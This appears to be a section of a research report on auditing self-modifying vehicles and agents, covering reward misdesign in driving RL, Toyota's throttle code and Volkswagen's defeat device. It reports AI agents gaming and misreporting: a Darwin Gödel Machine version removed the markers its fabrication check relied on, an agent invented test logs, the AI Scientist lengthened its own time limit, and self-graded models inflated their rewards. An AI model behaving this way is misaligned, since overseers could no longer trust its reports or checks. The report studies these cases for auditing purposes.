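The bonus shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack this form. An investigator who has the reward code can quickly check for this problem by adding up the bonuses around a closed loop. If the undiscounted total is positive, the bonus rewards the vehicle for going round in circles, and only the other terms in the reward can counteract that incentive.

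The best-known later case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a program trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

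DeepMind (2020) later explained the targets as a bonus that changed which policy was best. That fits the mathematics, but OpenAI said that the targets came with the game and that the team had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. A check of the scoring rules would have shown that progress around the course earned nothing directly. OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, and inferring a reward from many similar games, but its post doesn't report tests of these remedies. OpenAI also warned that a program trained on racing games, where leaving the road has minor consequences, might wrongly apply that lesson where the consequences are severe.

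Small wheeled robots have produced similar surprises. In *Problem and Setup*, a hobbyist's project log, a robot steering by a single camera first learned to drive in tight circles, so its builder added a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight. In Isaac Sim's tutorial *Exploring the RL problem*, the reward is forward speed multiplied by how well the robot lines up with a commanded direction. If the command points behind the robot, driving in reverse makes both numbers negative and their product positive, so the robots learned to reverse. According to the tutorial, this may be desirable, in which case it wouldn't count as reward exploitation. An auditor could not tell whether it does without a record of what the designer wanted.

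### What published driving rewards pay for

A penalty for not driving straight stops a robot from circling, but it also penalizes the robot for following a bend in the road. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found that researchers had trained simulated cars with such penalties. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen were all they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and the other six came from respected venues more focused on driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for close study and reconstructed the reward functions, largely by writing to their designers.

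They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 pay for a style of driving, and 2 more arguably do |
| Order of preference | A trip that people agree is worse earns more | 7 of 9 fail |
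| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 fail |
| Learnable loopholes | The trained vehicle shows bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until training goes well | 8 of the 8 whose designers described their process |
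| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, discount factor, stopping rules or length of a time step | 9 of 10 fail |

(Two of the checks cover nine papers because a collision seems to be impossible in the tenth paper's task.)

Shaping means adding rewards that guide a learner towards good behaviour, as the bicycle's bonus did. The 13 papers use rewards or penalties for behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking and changing lanes. The habits these encourage are reasonable but sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 papers are among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separates its shaping rewards from its real objective or offers a guarantee like the one Ng and colleagues proved.

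Knox and colleagues test each reward function's order of preference by comparing two trips. In one, the vehicle drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give a higher reward to the trip that ends in a crash.

The clearest example is the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers also use:

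reward = metres of progress + 0.05 × gain in speed − 0.00002 × damage − 2 × overlap with the pavement − 2 × overlap with the opposite lane

Speed is in kilometres per hour, and damage runs from 0 to 1. Wrecking the car therefore lowers the reward by 0.00002 points, which the car regains by moving forward 0.02 millimetres. On a 1 km route, Knox and colleagues score the crash at 501 points and staying parked at 0.

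Completing the trip earns 1,003 points, so the formula still rewards arriving much more than crashing. A car that could always avoid crashes without giving up progress would score higher by doing so, because a crash ends the trip and forfeits the remaining distance. The small penalty for damage matters when the only safe choice is to give up progress.

### How many crashes a reward function will accept

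The check on risk tolerance puts a number on that trade-off. Knox and colleagues ask how likely a trip must be to succeed before driving earns as much, on average, as staying put. If p is that probability and G is the total reward of a trip, then

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Take the reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing an intersection. It pays 1 point for reaching the far side, deducts 10 for a collision and deducts 0.01 for every time step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume a path about 20 metres long (six lane widths) and a successful crossing time of 4 seconds, or 20 steps. A car that doesn't move runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The three totals are:

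- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Solving for p gives 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.835, which means the car completes about five crossings for every crash. Those five crossings and the half crossing before the crash total about 110 metres, so this reward function favours driving over staying put even for a car that crashes about that often.

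The result depends heavily on the penalty for waiting. Isele and colleagues also trained on intersections where something blocks the view, with a time limit of 60 seconds. With the other assumptions unchanged, a car that stays parked there loses 3 points, and the break-even point falls to fewer than two successful crossings per crash. A car can therefore crash more often and still outscore a parked one at the intersections where it sees less, purely because the experiment allowed more time.

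The strictest of the nine reward functions allows about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, who would therefore crash roughly once every 2,000 km. Holding a vehicle to even that standard would mean raising the collision penalty in the intersection reward from 10 points to about 180,000.

These figures are rough because they rest on assumed routes and speeds and leave out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where road safety is the wrong standard. Knox and colleagues also analyse formulas rather than the driving that resulted from them. Better assumptions probably wouldn't close a gap of three orders of magnitude or more, but the gap applies to research prototypes, mostly in simulators, and doesn't show how often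 any car on the road will crash.

Designers also have a practical reason to use small crash penalties. An untrained vehicle crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could instead start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves, but they leave testing this to future work. If a vehicle were trained with a rising penalty, an auditor would also have to establish which penalty was in force when the vehicle acquired a particular habit.

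The delivery vehicle's formula has no term for a crash. In a collision, the vehicle would lose only the rest of the shift's kilometres and perhaps 5 points for braking hard just before the impact. Edit 19 made this worse by removing the 5-point penalty, but the people who wrote the original code had already left out a crash term.

### Loopholes that testing removes and records that it leaves out

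Knox and colleagues found nothing as blatant as the boat in the lagoon. The nearest case is a car that Jaritz and colleagues trained in a racing game, with a reward for staying near the centre of the track. They acknowledged that the car did not take the best racing line, partly because it always steered back towards the centre.

Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error explains why there are no worse cases. If designers see a car driving in circles, they change the reward and retrain the car before publishing. This process removes loopholes that someone noticed under test conditions, but it can leave subtler ones in place. Knox and colleagues know of no research on its consequences.

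For loopholes that are hard to see, they suggest computing the reward for the trip as the vehicle drove it, then changing the trip as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour and computing the reward again. If the original trip earns more, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. This may be the most useful of the eight checks for an audit after the fact, since it needs only the reward code and a recorded trip. For a vehicle that edits its own code, the auditor would need the evaluator that was in use when the vehicle learned the behaviour.

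That requires records, which research papers have often left incomplete. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave the full reward function, discount factor, stopping rules and time step. They asked for the missing details but did not always get them. Min, first author on a 2019 paper about highway driving, did not know how much simulated time a step represented and no longer had access to the length of the route, so Knox and colleagues had to assume 30 steps per second and a route of 1 km. Within a few years of publication, nobody in the exchange could fully reconstruct what the car had been optimising, even though no program had edited anything and the car's builders were willing to help.

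### Newer experiments with bicycles and cars

Some newer papers disclose more about their rewards. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a simulated bicycle with a weighted sum of two terms, one that rewards staying close to a path and one that penalizes leaning. The terms conflict because a bicycle has to lean to follow a curve. The paper states this conflict and varies the weights in its experiments, including a setting that turns the leaning penalty off. By contrast, of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only two came from papers that acknowledged the shaping.

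*CycleRL* (2026) trains a controller in simulation for use on a real bicycle. The reward function includes a constant bonus for each time step the bicycle stays in operation, a bonus for holding the commanded speed, and penalties for abrupt control movements. A bicycle riding in circles would earn the constant bonus as much as any other, so the other terms have to make it go where its designers want. According to the paper, reward shaping still involves important engineering decisions.

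In *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2026) deliberately trains a car to make other cars crash on a simulated highway. The other cars run fixed programs for adaptive cruise control (which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead) and for changing lanes. The learning car gets a large reward for causing a collision and a smaller, steady one for driving forward and fast. According to AIhub's *Reinforcement learning applied to autonomous vehicles* (2026), it learned to swerve and brake so that the vehicles behind it would collide. Chang reports that this also worked when the traffic started in unfamiliar positions, but gives no collision rates, so it is hard to say how vulnerable the fixed programs are.

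An auditor could use this method to test a suspect edit. They could train such an opponent against the delivery vehicle as it was before edit 47, and then against the version after it, to see whether the shorter following distance had made a crash easier to provoke. Unlike replaying the vehicle's logs, this would cover situations that the vehicle never met on the road.

Another of Chang's experiments shows that a driving habit can come from something other than the reward. One program, the teacher, learned to drive on a straight, empty road. It then suggested actions to a second program, the student, which was learning on a road with curves and merging traffic. The teacher handled the throttle badly on the student's road, and the student became more cautious and drove more slowly. An investigator who looked only at the student's reward might not find out why it drove this way.

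### When a program writes the reward

In trial-and-error reward design, someone writes a reward, trains a vehicle, watches how it drives, then changes the reward and trains again. A language model that writes code could in principle take over any of these steps, or write the driving program itself. If people then review the result and freeze it, the vehicle is like those in the fixed-code experiments, except that perhaps nobody will remember why each term is in the reward. If this process keeps running in service, the reward becomes another piece of code that differs between versions.

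Knox and colleagues accept changing the main reward after watching a vehicle drive only if the driving has changed the designer's view of good performance. A program that revised the reward automatically would need another measure to judge whether each new version was better. That measure would then be the real objective, and any gap in it would affect every new reward. Suppose a language model revised the delivery vehicle's reward and kept whichever version produced the most kilometres per shift. It could end up with a reward that has no braking penalty, without touching the logger, because vehicles trained without the penalty cover more ground. The auditor would then find hard braking recorded accurately in the log but not penalized by the reward.

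*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a system with most of these parts but no vehicle, in which a language model trained by reinforcement edits the script that trains another model. No research preprint seems to describe an experiment in which a simulated vehicle edits its own code under a reward and researchers then audit the edits, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest one is *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026), which tests whether models can identify edits that tamper with an evaluator, but it studies software agents rather than vehicles.

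Such an experiment looks feasible, since the simulators exist and so do learners that exploit a badly chosen reward. The experimenters would keep a sealed copy of the original evaluator and a full record of every edit, but give auditors only what a real vehicle might have saved. By rerunning the vehicle's history with any one edit blocked, the experimenters could learn which edits had changed the driving and which had only allowed later edits to be accepted. In the delivery vehicle's case, they could then check whether an auditor who correctly blamed edit 47 for the short following distance had also found edit 19.

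## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves

Coding agents are the closest thing to self-modifying vehicles that researchers have studied under controlled conditions. A coding agent is a program in which a language model completes software tasks by reading, writing and running code, and some can edit their own source code. They don't drive, and their mistakes hurt nobody, but the researchers could keep every version along with its score, a record that crash investigators can't count on having.

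### Three early experiments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small puzzles in which a program moves around a grid one cell at a time. The program loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. In the self-modification puzzle, a flask of whisky is worth 5 points, but after drinking it the program makes 90 per cent of its moves at random. Drinking therefore raises the total score only if the random moves add fewer than about five steps.

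Each puzzle also has a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In the whisky puzzle this score equals the reward, so a program that drinks the whisky does badly on both, much like the theory's ignorant agent, which ignores how its future self will act. Leike and colleagues found that two standard reinforcement-learning programs learned to collect the visible reward quite well across the set but had difficulty reaching the maximum in puzzles of this kind.

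The puzzle's designers scripted the only possible modification, which changed one setting. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) rebuilt the puzzle on a smaller grid, where the whisky leaves that setting unchanged and instead overrides most of the moves that the program chooses. The program moves erratically in both versions, which shows how easily a self-modification can become a change in the surroundings. Researchers still use the puzzle, now with language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists it as a test of robustness to self-modification, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the whisky to the model only as an "item" worth 5 points, so the model has to discover the harm from experience.

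Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022), in *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, let a small language model rewrite the few lines of its own code that set the number and size of its layers. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote eight altered versions of those lines. The procedure briefly trained each resulting model on the same 1,024 examples and kept the one with the lowest average error, or the original if none did better. The model had learned to make random changes to four settings, such as widening a layer by 30 per cent, so any improvement came from the selection.

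In Sheng and Padmanabhan's algorithm as written, each candidate also supplies the training function and dataset used to score it, so a candidate could have won by switching to an easier dataset. They report no such case, presumably because the model had been trained only to change four numbers.

Two years later, a system did loosen a limit by editing its code. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Each run of its code had a two-hour limit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces two of the system's edits. In one, after hitting the limit, the system changed it from two hours to four instead of making the experiment faster. In the other, it added a line that made the script relaunch itself repeatedly until it crashed.

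This is self-modification only in a loose sense. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, reports that the system edits an experiment script that the user supplies. The system did not rewrite the program that generates the ideas, and its edit loosened a time limit without changing a score. The design also encouraged this edit, because when an experiment failed or ran out of time, the system sent the error to a coding assistant to fix, and a longer limit does fix a time-out. The independent test found several experiments that would not run, and one that was supposed to compare four settings but used the same setting throughout. Clumsy repair explains the longer limit at least as well as an attempt to escape control does.

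### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the code under revision really is the agent's own. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole. Each round adds a branch to a growing family tree:

1. The procedure picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
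2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real faults in open-source software. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it then solves over 40 per cent and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
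5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child does not have to outscore its parent to survive, whereas a candidate in the delivery vehicle must outscore the current version. The score affects how often the child becomes a parent in turn. Each version gets a weight, and its chance of selection is proportional to that weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

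The first factor gives more weight to versions with high scores, and the second to versions that the search has explored little. For example, a version that solves half the tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050. A version that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no children gets 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be chosen. The search excludes only versions with a perfect score.

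The language model that powered the agent was frozen, so no reward adjusted its weights, and an evolutionary search selected among the agent's edits. This is therefore not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The edits changed the agent's tools, its instructions and the order in which it worked, but the agent could not edit the search procedure or the archive. Each difference between two versions is therefore in readable code, so the agent is easier to audit than a vehicle whose network also keeps learning.

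### What the edits achieved

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent. It could view part of a file and replace a single passage. It also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. These are the best scores, in per cent:

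| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent writes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best version so far is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Only the latest working version is kept | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The full system's score on SWE-bench rose by 30 points. When the starting agent wrote all the edits, the score rose by 19, which suggests that letting improved versions write the edits accounts for the other 11. This comparison rests on single expensive runs, but three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 with a standard deviation of 2.3, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap that size. Keeping an archive of earlier versions to build on mattered more. A system that always built on its latest version barely improved, because one bad edit made the next one harder to write. Even in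 the full system, only 51.3 per cent of the new versions could still edit code.

The delivery vehicle builds on its highest-scoring version, so it most resembles the system that always picks the best parent. That system missed versions that were temporarily worse but led to better ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. An auditor who traced a behaviour back through such a lineage and looked only at the edits that raised the score could miss the edit that caused it.

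The headline figures probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Zhou and colleagues warn in their survey that when the same test cases are used to build, select and report on an agent, fitting the evaluator can look like general progress. The Polyglot results give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on 50 tasks but 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so roughly two-thirds of the apparent gain remained. Zhang and colleagues give no such figure for the whole of SWE-bench.

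The model that proposed improvements also saw the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and edits and found no memorised answers, and some of the gains carried over to another benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. But when they ran the agent that evolved on Polyglot with two other language models, its lead over the starting agent shrank to little more than 1 point. They describe this too as evidence that the improvements generalise, which seems generous.

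### The run that removed its markers

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that sometimes reported tests it had never run. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a command and a plausible result as plain text without calling any tool. The invented log then became part of the model's input, so the agent continued as though its changes had passed the tests.

Zhang and colleagues tried using the system to stop fabricated tool use. They replaced the usual score with one from 0 to 2, averaged over three SWE-bench tasks. A version earned the first point by producing no fabricated tool use, and the second by using tools in every call to the model. To catch fabrications, the agent's code added special markers to its records whenever it really used a tool. If the model later imitated such a record in its own text, it would copy the markers too, so the checking code searched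 that text for them. The agent could not see the checking code while it edited itself, and it was instructed to leave the markers alone.

In a search of 150 rounds, version 96 scored 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and tried remedies such as deleting claims about tools that had not run. Version 114 reached the perfect 2.0 after only two edits, the second of which removed the markers from the records. The check relied on those markers to detect imitated records, so it found nothing wrong even though the problem of fabrication had not been solved.

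The edit looks like routine cleanup. It replaces the marked lines with a neater record of each tool's name, input and result, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". The new code doesn't refer to the check, and an auditor who didn't know what the markers were for might well have approved the edit.

By the definitions used for the delivery vehicle, this was reward tampering, specifically tampering with the evaluator's input. The edit left the checking code unchanged but removed the data that code relied on. Edit 19 worked similarly when it stopped the logger from recording hard brakes. An auditor could also use a similar remedy here, restoring the original markers and rerunning version 114 to see whether it still gets a perfect score.

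The researchers noticed because they were reviewing the code changes as well as the scores, though a perfect score after two edits would have been a good reason to look. Sakana AI credits the archive, which preserved the lineage of every change. The archive could serve as evidence because the agent could not rewrite it, and a vehicle's edit log would need the same protection.

How often this happens is unclear. Sakana AI writes that the markers disappeared "in some cases", and the paper describes one in detail. Zhang and colleagues write that tampering and other ways of gaming the score occurred more often when the agent could read the checking code, but they give no rates. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they generated.

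*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Gödel Agent uses monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program while it runs. These changes may not be saved to disk, so an investigator who copied only the stored code could miss them. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its tools in the middle of a task. If a vehicle did this during a trip, its software at the time of a crash might differ from its software at departure.

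### Safety lost without an attack on the score

The agent in version 114 scored well because the measurement had failed. An accurate score can also rise while something it doesn't measure gets worse. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution and look for it in an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow. Changes to tools and workflow can be self-modification in the sense used here, but changes to weights or memory may leave the code untouched.

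One before-and-after comparison tested the effect of memory on a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and summarised its attempts as strategies. Beforehand, it refused 99.4 per cent of the requests in a test of harmful code generation, and the other 0.6 per cent succeeded. With the strategies added to its prompt and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4 per cent, and 20.6 per cent succeeded. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The comparison doesn't show whether the strategies caused the drop in refusals or whether any long text about fixing code would have done the same.

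The tests of weights show more clearly how safety changes over time. Shao and colleagues had two models with 7 billion parameters train themselves for 200 steps on coding problems the models had written, and measured the share of safe responses to harmful requests every 10 steps. The share trended downwards throughout. They also compared several other models before and after similar self-training, and every one had become less safe. One agent that operates a computer no longer tended to avoid phishing sites.

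Another experiment tested whether models take shortcuts that succeeded in the past. The researchers wrote 40 cases, each with a record of earlier actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. For example, a customer-service agent might see that refunds had earned good ratings, then offer one that nobody had asked for. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models chose the action with the better record over the interests of the user or the business. This behaviour is close to reward exploitation. But because the researchers wrote the records by hand, the results are better evidence of how models respond to a misleading memory than of how often they would acquire one. The researchers report similar results when the memory came from simulated conversations.

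In tests involving code, agents built on leading models created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in more than 76 per cent of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93 per cent of the time. These results show that code written by agents can be unsafe, but they do not show that it becomes less safe with each edit.

A vehicle could have the same problem even if its logs were accurate. Suppose it slows down near schools even when nobody is there, and the score measures only distance and hard braking. Edits that made it drive faster near schools would raise the score until it no longer slowed down there, and comparing recorded scores with recomputed ones would reveal nothing wrong.

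### Models that grade their own work

The Darwin Gödel Machine never adjusted its model's weights. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) adjusted weights through reinforcement learning in the strict sense to test whether a model inflates the grades it gives itself when those grades are its reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

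The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the "Honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer on a scale from 0 to 1, but the outside measure still set the reward. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between their results suggests an effect of the reward rather than the act of grading.

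In theory, a model in the last condition should act like the hedonistic agent and always give itself the top grade of 1. If honest work earns at most 0.2 on average, the model receives on average at least 0.8 less reward each time it grades itself honestly, and later rewards can't make up the difference.

In the summarising task, grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so coupling the grade to the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the excess. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. For film reviews, the inflation was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75 per cent of the sums right, so a model can learn the task while inflating its grades.

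The baseline of 0.55 needs some care because ROUGE, the quality measure for summaries, counts overlap with a reference text. A good summary in different words can score low, so a fair self-grade could look inflated. This matters less when comparing the two self-grading conditions, because both use the same measure. Africa and Ting acknowledge that results from two small models and three tasks may not predict what larger models do.

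The result is relevant to vehicles whose driving program and evaluator share a component, but it is a limiting case because the experimenters gave the model direct control of its reward. Edit 19 affected the reward indirectly, through the code. In the experiment, the extra inflation disappeared when the grade no longer set the reward.

### Drift and tampering

In an audit, drift and tampering call for different searches. Tampering may come down to one edit that someone can find and undo. Drift is spread over many changes, each of which may look harmless. The experiments divide as follows:

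| Experiment | What changed | Time course | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | One decisive edit, the second in its lineage | Tampering with the evaluator's input |
| The AI Scientist | An experiment script | One edit in each reported case | Loosening of a limit, with no score involved |
| Self-grading models | Weights | Up to 500 rounds | Control of the reward, learned gradually |
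| Self-training models | Weights | 200 steps, tested every 10 | Drift in something the training did not reward |
| Agent with stored strategies | Memory | Three rounds, tested before and after | Loss of safety, with an unknown path |

None of these experiments shows objective drift through a long chain of code edits, the failure that the delivery vehicle illustrates. The self-training models come closest, but their code did not change, and nobody checked whether a reviewer would have approved each step. The whisky puzzle involves a single scripted change, and the model of Sheng and Padmanabhan selected among changes to its own size.

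The missing experiment could use an existing system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose archive holds a chain of working versions for each successful agent. Researchers could give every version in the chain a safety test that played no part in its selection, such as the harmful-code test that Shao and colleagues used. A steady fall in the safety score along the chain would be evidence of drift through edits. If the score fell at one edit and stayed down, an auditor would have reason to suspect that edit. To rule out chance, researchers would also need chains built from edits chosen without regard to the performance score that the system normally uses to select versions.

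### Would better-guarded tests remove the problem?

A sceptic can blame most of these failures on poor test design. The AI Scientist's time limit was in code that the system could edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's markers were in the agent's own files. Africa and Ting deliberately gave the model control of the reward, and Shao and colleagues wrote the misleading memories themselves. On this view, the experiments show that programs under selection find loopholes, which engineers already knew, and a competent manufacturer would close them.

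Some evidence supports the sceptic. Hiding the checking code reduced gaming in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and decoupling the grade from the reward reduced inflation in the self-grading experiment. The failures also come from only a few set-ups, and we lack the rates needed to estimate how often a well-guarded system would fail. Version 114 is therefore not evidence of what self-editing programs usually do.

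Zhang and colleagues had tried to guard that test by hiding the checking code, forbidding changes to the markers and keeping the archive out of reach. But they overlooked that the check depended on something the agent's own code produced. Protecting an evaluator also means protecting everything it reads, which in a vehicle is a long list. Even an evaluator on a sealed computer depends on sensors and on the code that turns their signals into a speed or a distance. If the vehicle can edit that code, it can change the score without touching the evaluator. Moving the code out of reach would help, but it would also limit what the vehicle can improve.

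The sceptic's explanation also fits the self-training results poorly. Those models became less safe without altering any measurement, because their training did not reward safety. A sealed evaluator would still have scored their coding correctly. To detect the decline, someone would have had to think of measuring safety separately and do so after each change.

So the sceptic is probably right that better guards would prevent many cases of tampering like those in the experiments. After a crash, the auditor would still need to check whether the guards covered the evaluator's inputs as well as its code, and whether anyone was measuring the behaviour that failed.

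## Investigations of real vehicles and the records they leave

The researchers who caught version 114 removing its markers had a record of every edit and could read the code at any time. Investigators of real cars have had to get evidence from manufacturers, courts, repair portals and, in two cases, enthusiasts who trade or recover car data. Engineers made every change to the software in these cars, so the investigations show how hard the work already is when vehicles don't rewrite their own code.

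### Two examinations of Toyota's throttle code

In 2010, after many drivers complained that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, the US road safety regulator asked NASA engineers whether the electronic throttle could be the cause. Toyota gave them access to its source code. Over ten months, they analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and tested cars. Their February 2011 report identified no electronic fault that would explain the dangerous cases. But NASA also wrote that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a complex system free of errors, and that finding no proof that the throttle was to blame did not clear it.

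The second examination came through the courts. In September 2007, a 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, led a team that read Toyota's code in a secure room for well over a year. At the trial in October 2013, he told the jury that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the programs on the engine computer. That program helped control the throttle and ran several of the safeguards, so the throttle could stay open with nothing to close it. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

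The two teams disagreed partly because they had different evidence. By Barr's account, NASA did not have the code for a second chip that monitored the main processor. Toyota had also told NASA that the main processor's memory could correct its own errors, which was untrue of the 2005 Camry. NASA took one critical region of memory to be at most 41 per cent full, whereas Barr's team calculated that it could reach 94 per cent. If that region overflows, it can corrupt the data next to it. NASA may have analysed the code carefully but started from wrong premises about the hardware.

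Neither team could establish what had happened inside Bookout's car. A corrupted bit in working memory disappears when the engine is switched off, leaving no record. Barr showed that the software could fail in this way, and the jury had to decide from the circumstances whether it had. Toyota maintained that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. Similarly, an auditor with the complete code of a self-modifying vehicle might be able to show what edit 47 makes possible, but not that it caused the crash.

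### Dating a change across 926 firmware images

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that polluted much more on the road than in emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating on the tests in September 2015, but few technical details became public. In 2017, Contag, Li and colleagues analyzed the cars' firmware (the software stored in the engine computer) and described in *How They Did It* how the cheating worked and how it had changed over time.

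Emissions tests take place on rollers and follow a published speed profile, which fixes how far the car should have travelled at each second. Volkswagen's software began each trip in its clean mode if the temperatures and air pressure were within broad limits. It then compared the distance travelled over time with stored upper and lower limits for each known test. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every test, the software treated the trip as ordinary driving and switched to settings that in some cases let the car emit up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Regulators call such a mechanism a defeat device.

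Contag and colleagues obtained their firmware images without a court order. They took most of them from a portal that Volkswagen runs to supply official firmware to repair shops. Others came from car tuners, who also circulate function sheets, confidential documents that describe what each part of the software does. The sheets carried the copyright of Bosch, which makes the engine computer. The researchers could not be completely certain that the sheets were authentic, but they checked key elements against the code.

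The older documents describe a device without distance curves, which first appear in a version dated May 2007. Later versions check more test profiles, seven at first and then ten from 2009. The software rules out the three newest profiles if the driver turns the steering wheel more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second, presumably because a car on rollers has no need to steer.

To follow the device across many versions, the researchers built a program called CurveDiff. They could not easily run the firmware outside a car, so CurveDiff examines the code without running it:

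1. It finds every place where the code looks up a value on a stored curve.
2. It pairs lookups that use the same input but different curves, and checks that the results serve as the lower and upper limits on one quantity.
3. It extracts the two curves and compares them with the published test profiles.

This approach doesn't depend on the names programmers chose. Its findings are also hard to explain away, because code whose limits closely follow an official test has few innocent uses. CurveDiff found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 images, which spanned eight years. UC San Diego, where three of the researchers worked, called the project a year-long investigation.

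Dates obtained this way are approximate. The timestamp on an image roughly matches its release, and the oldest known version with a feature shows only that the feature existed by then. The method also depends on copies of the software turning up in workshops and on tuning forums, which happens because thousands of cars run identical software. A vehicle that had edited its own code 64 times would be the only source of its software, and each edit might have overwritten the previous version.

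Identifying who was responsible also required more than reading the code. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had written both this device and a simpler one in the Fiat 500X, and that the carmakers had enabled them by setting constants, the adjustable numbers that fit the general software to a particular car. Two cars could therefore run the same code with the device active in only one of them. Edit 19 of the delivery vehicle also changes a single number, and an auditor who compared only the program's logic and ignored its settings would miss it.

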